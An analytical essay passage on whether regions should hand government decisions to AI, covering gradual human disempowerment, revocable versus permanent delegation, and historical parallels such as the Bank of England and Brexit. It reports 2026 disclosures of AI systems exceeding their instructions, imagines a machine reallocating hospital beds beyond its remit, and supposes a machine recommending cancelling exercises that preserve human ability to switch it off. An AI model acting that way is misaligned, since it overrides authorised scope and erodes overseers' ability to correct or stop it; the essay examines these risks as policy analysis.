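AI could make most states more like oil states. About 60% of American GDP now pays for labour. If machines did most of the work, governments would tax profits instead of wages, and would have less reason to care whether citizens were educated or content. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders. Machines might draft and interpret laws too complicated for anyone to use without another machine. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws meant.

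People could lose their influence without anyone planning it, because firms and governments that kept people in charge would tend to lose to competitors that did not. The obvious remedies can also backfire. If the state supports people who no longer earn wages, they come to depend on it just as it stops needing them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could be effectively irreversible, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

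*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is questionable, because if AI put millions of people out of work, they might elect governments that restricted it long before they lost the power to do so.

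People's political influence is also less closely tied to their economic usefulness than the oil states suggest. Norway was already a settled democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those votes count only because human officials, judges and soldiers, whom AI might also replace, respect the results. They offer more mechanisms and historical parallels than measurements, so it is hard to tell how likely the outcome is. They do propose ways to track it, such as measuring the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI.

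### What 2026 shows about trust

The case for a handover depends on the system serving people and keeping to the role they give it. In 2026 the most capable systems did not do this reliably. Several times that year, AI companies disclosed that their systems had gone beyond their instructions in tests or training, and some companies paused work as a result.

Staying within an authorised scope matters in government because a delegate that exceeds it usurps power. A health board that let a machine manage ambulances would need to know that the machine would not start reallocating hospital beds, even if doing so seemed helpful.

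A company that finds such a fault before release can still withhold the system, partly because nobody outside depends on it yet. A region whose hospitals already ran on the system could not drop it so easily. The disclosed failures are weak evidence about what someone might eventually build, because nobody designed the systems of 2026 to be the superintelligence that supporters of handover describe. But the failures do show that a developer's good intentions are not enough, and that a government would need its own evidence before trusting a system with binding decisions.

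### Taking decisions back

A region could get some of the benefits by handing over only some decisions. Britain did something similar in 1997, when it let the Bank of England set interest rates. Ministers still choose the inflation target and can override the Bank in extreme circumstances, and Parliament can change the law. A machine could run ambulances or hospital schedules on similar terms. Its mistakes would mostly stay within that field, and officials elsewhere would keep their skills. But fields affect each other. A machine that controls the ambulances partly determines which hospitals can survive, so its real power may grow even if the law never changes.

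Under a revocable delegation, the region could hand over nearly all its decisions and get most of the benefits of a full handover, as long as the machine did well. But the right to take decisions back would become less valuable as the region's own planners lost their skills. Suppose that returning to human planners would cause 50 deaths in the first year because they were out of practice. Residents would probably tolerate a machine whose bad decisions caused 20 deaths, since dismissing it would at first be worse. The more they depended on the machine, the further its decisions could drift from what they wanted before they had reason to dismiss it.

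Britain's departure from the European Union shows that people can take back a power long after giving it up. British governments had left trade negotiations to European institutions since 1973. After the 2016 referendum, they had to rebuild their expertise, and they recruited a New Zealander, Crawford Falconer, as chief trade negotiation adviser. Rebuilding it took years and cost a great deal, but other countries still had experienced negotiators whom Britain could hire. If every country had given the work to machines, there might have been no experienced negotiators left.

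A permanent handover would stop a future majority or a would-be dictator from switching off a machine that was protecting a minority, which is a real danger if the handover can be revoked. Constitutions entrench rights for much the same reason. But a permanent handover has to be right the first time, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that in advance. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a single person who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. The judge might stop a disaster, but might also veto a good future because it was strange. Yudkowsky points out that most Americans of 1800, including many opponents of slavery, would have been horrified by the America of 2000.

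Yudkowsky thought that the programmers must never steer a running system towards results they preferred, but could stop it before a final decision to set it "irrevocably in motion". Before that decision, he wanted proof that the system was better than its makers at checking that such a system works sensibly. Even with that proof, it is unclear why the decision should be irrevocable. A revocable system that worked perfectly could run forever, because nobody would have a reason to stop it. Making it irrevocable helps only if people's power to stop it would do more harm than good, and anyone who claims this has to be very confident about both the machine and everyone who will ever live under it.

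A region could practise taking back control from the machine so that it remained able to do so. For one week a year, human planners could run the hospitals with the machine switched off, and the region could publish how much worse the service became. If the gap widened each year, residents would know they were losing the ability to take back control, and they could train more planners or return some decisions to people. But each exercise would make patients wait longer, and might cause deaths, to preserve an option the region might never use. Residents would be tempted to cancel the exercise in a good year, and a machine that served their immediate wants might recommend doing so.
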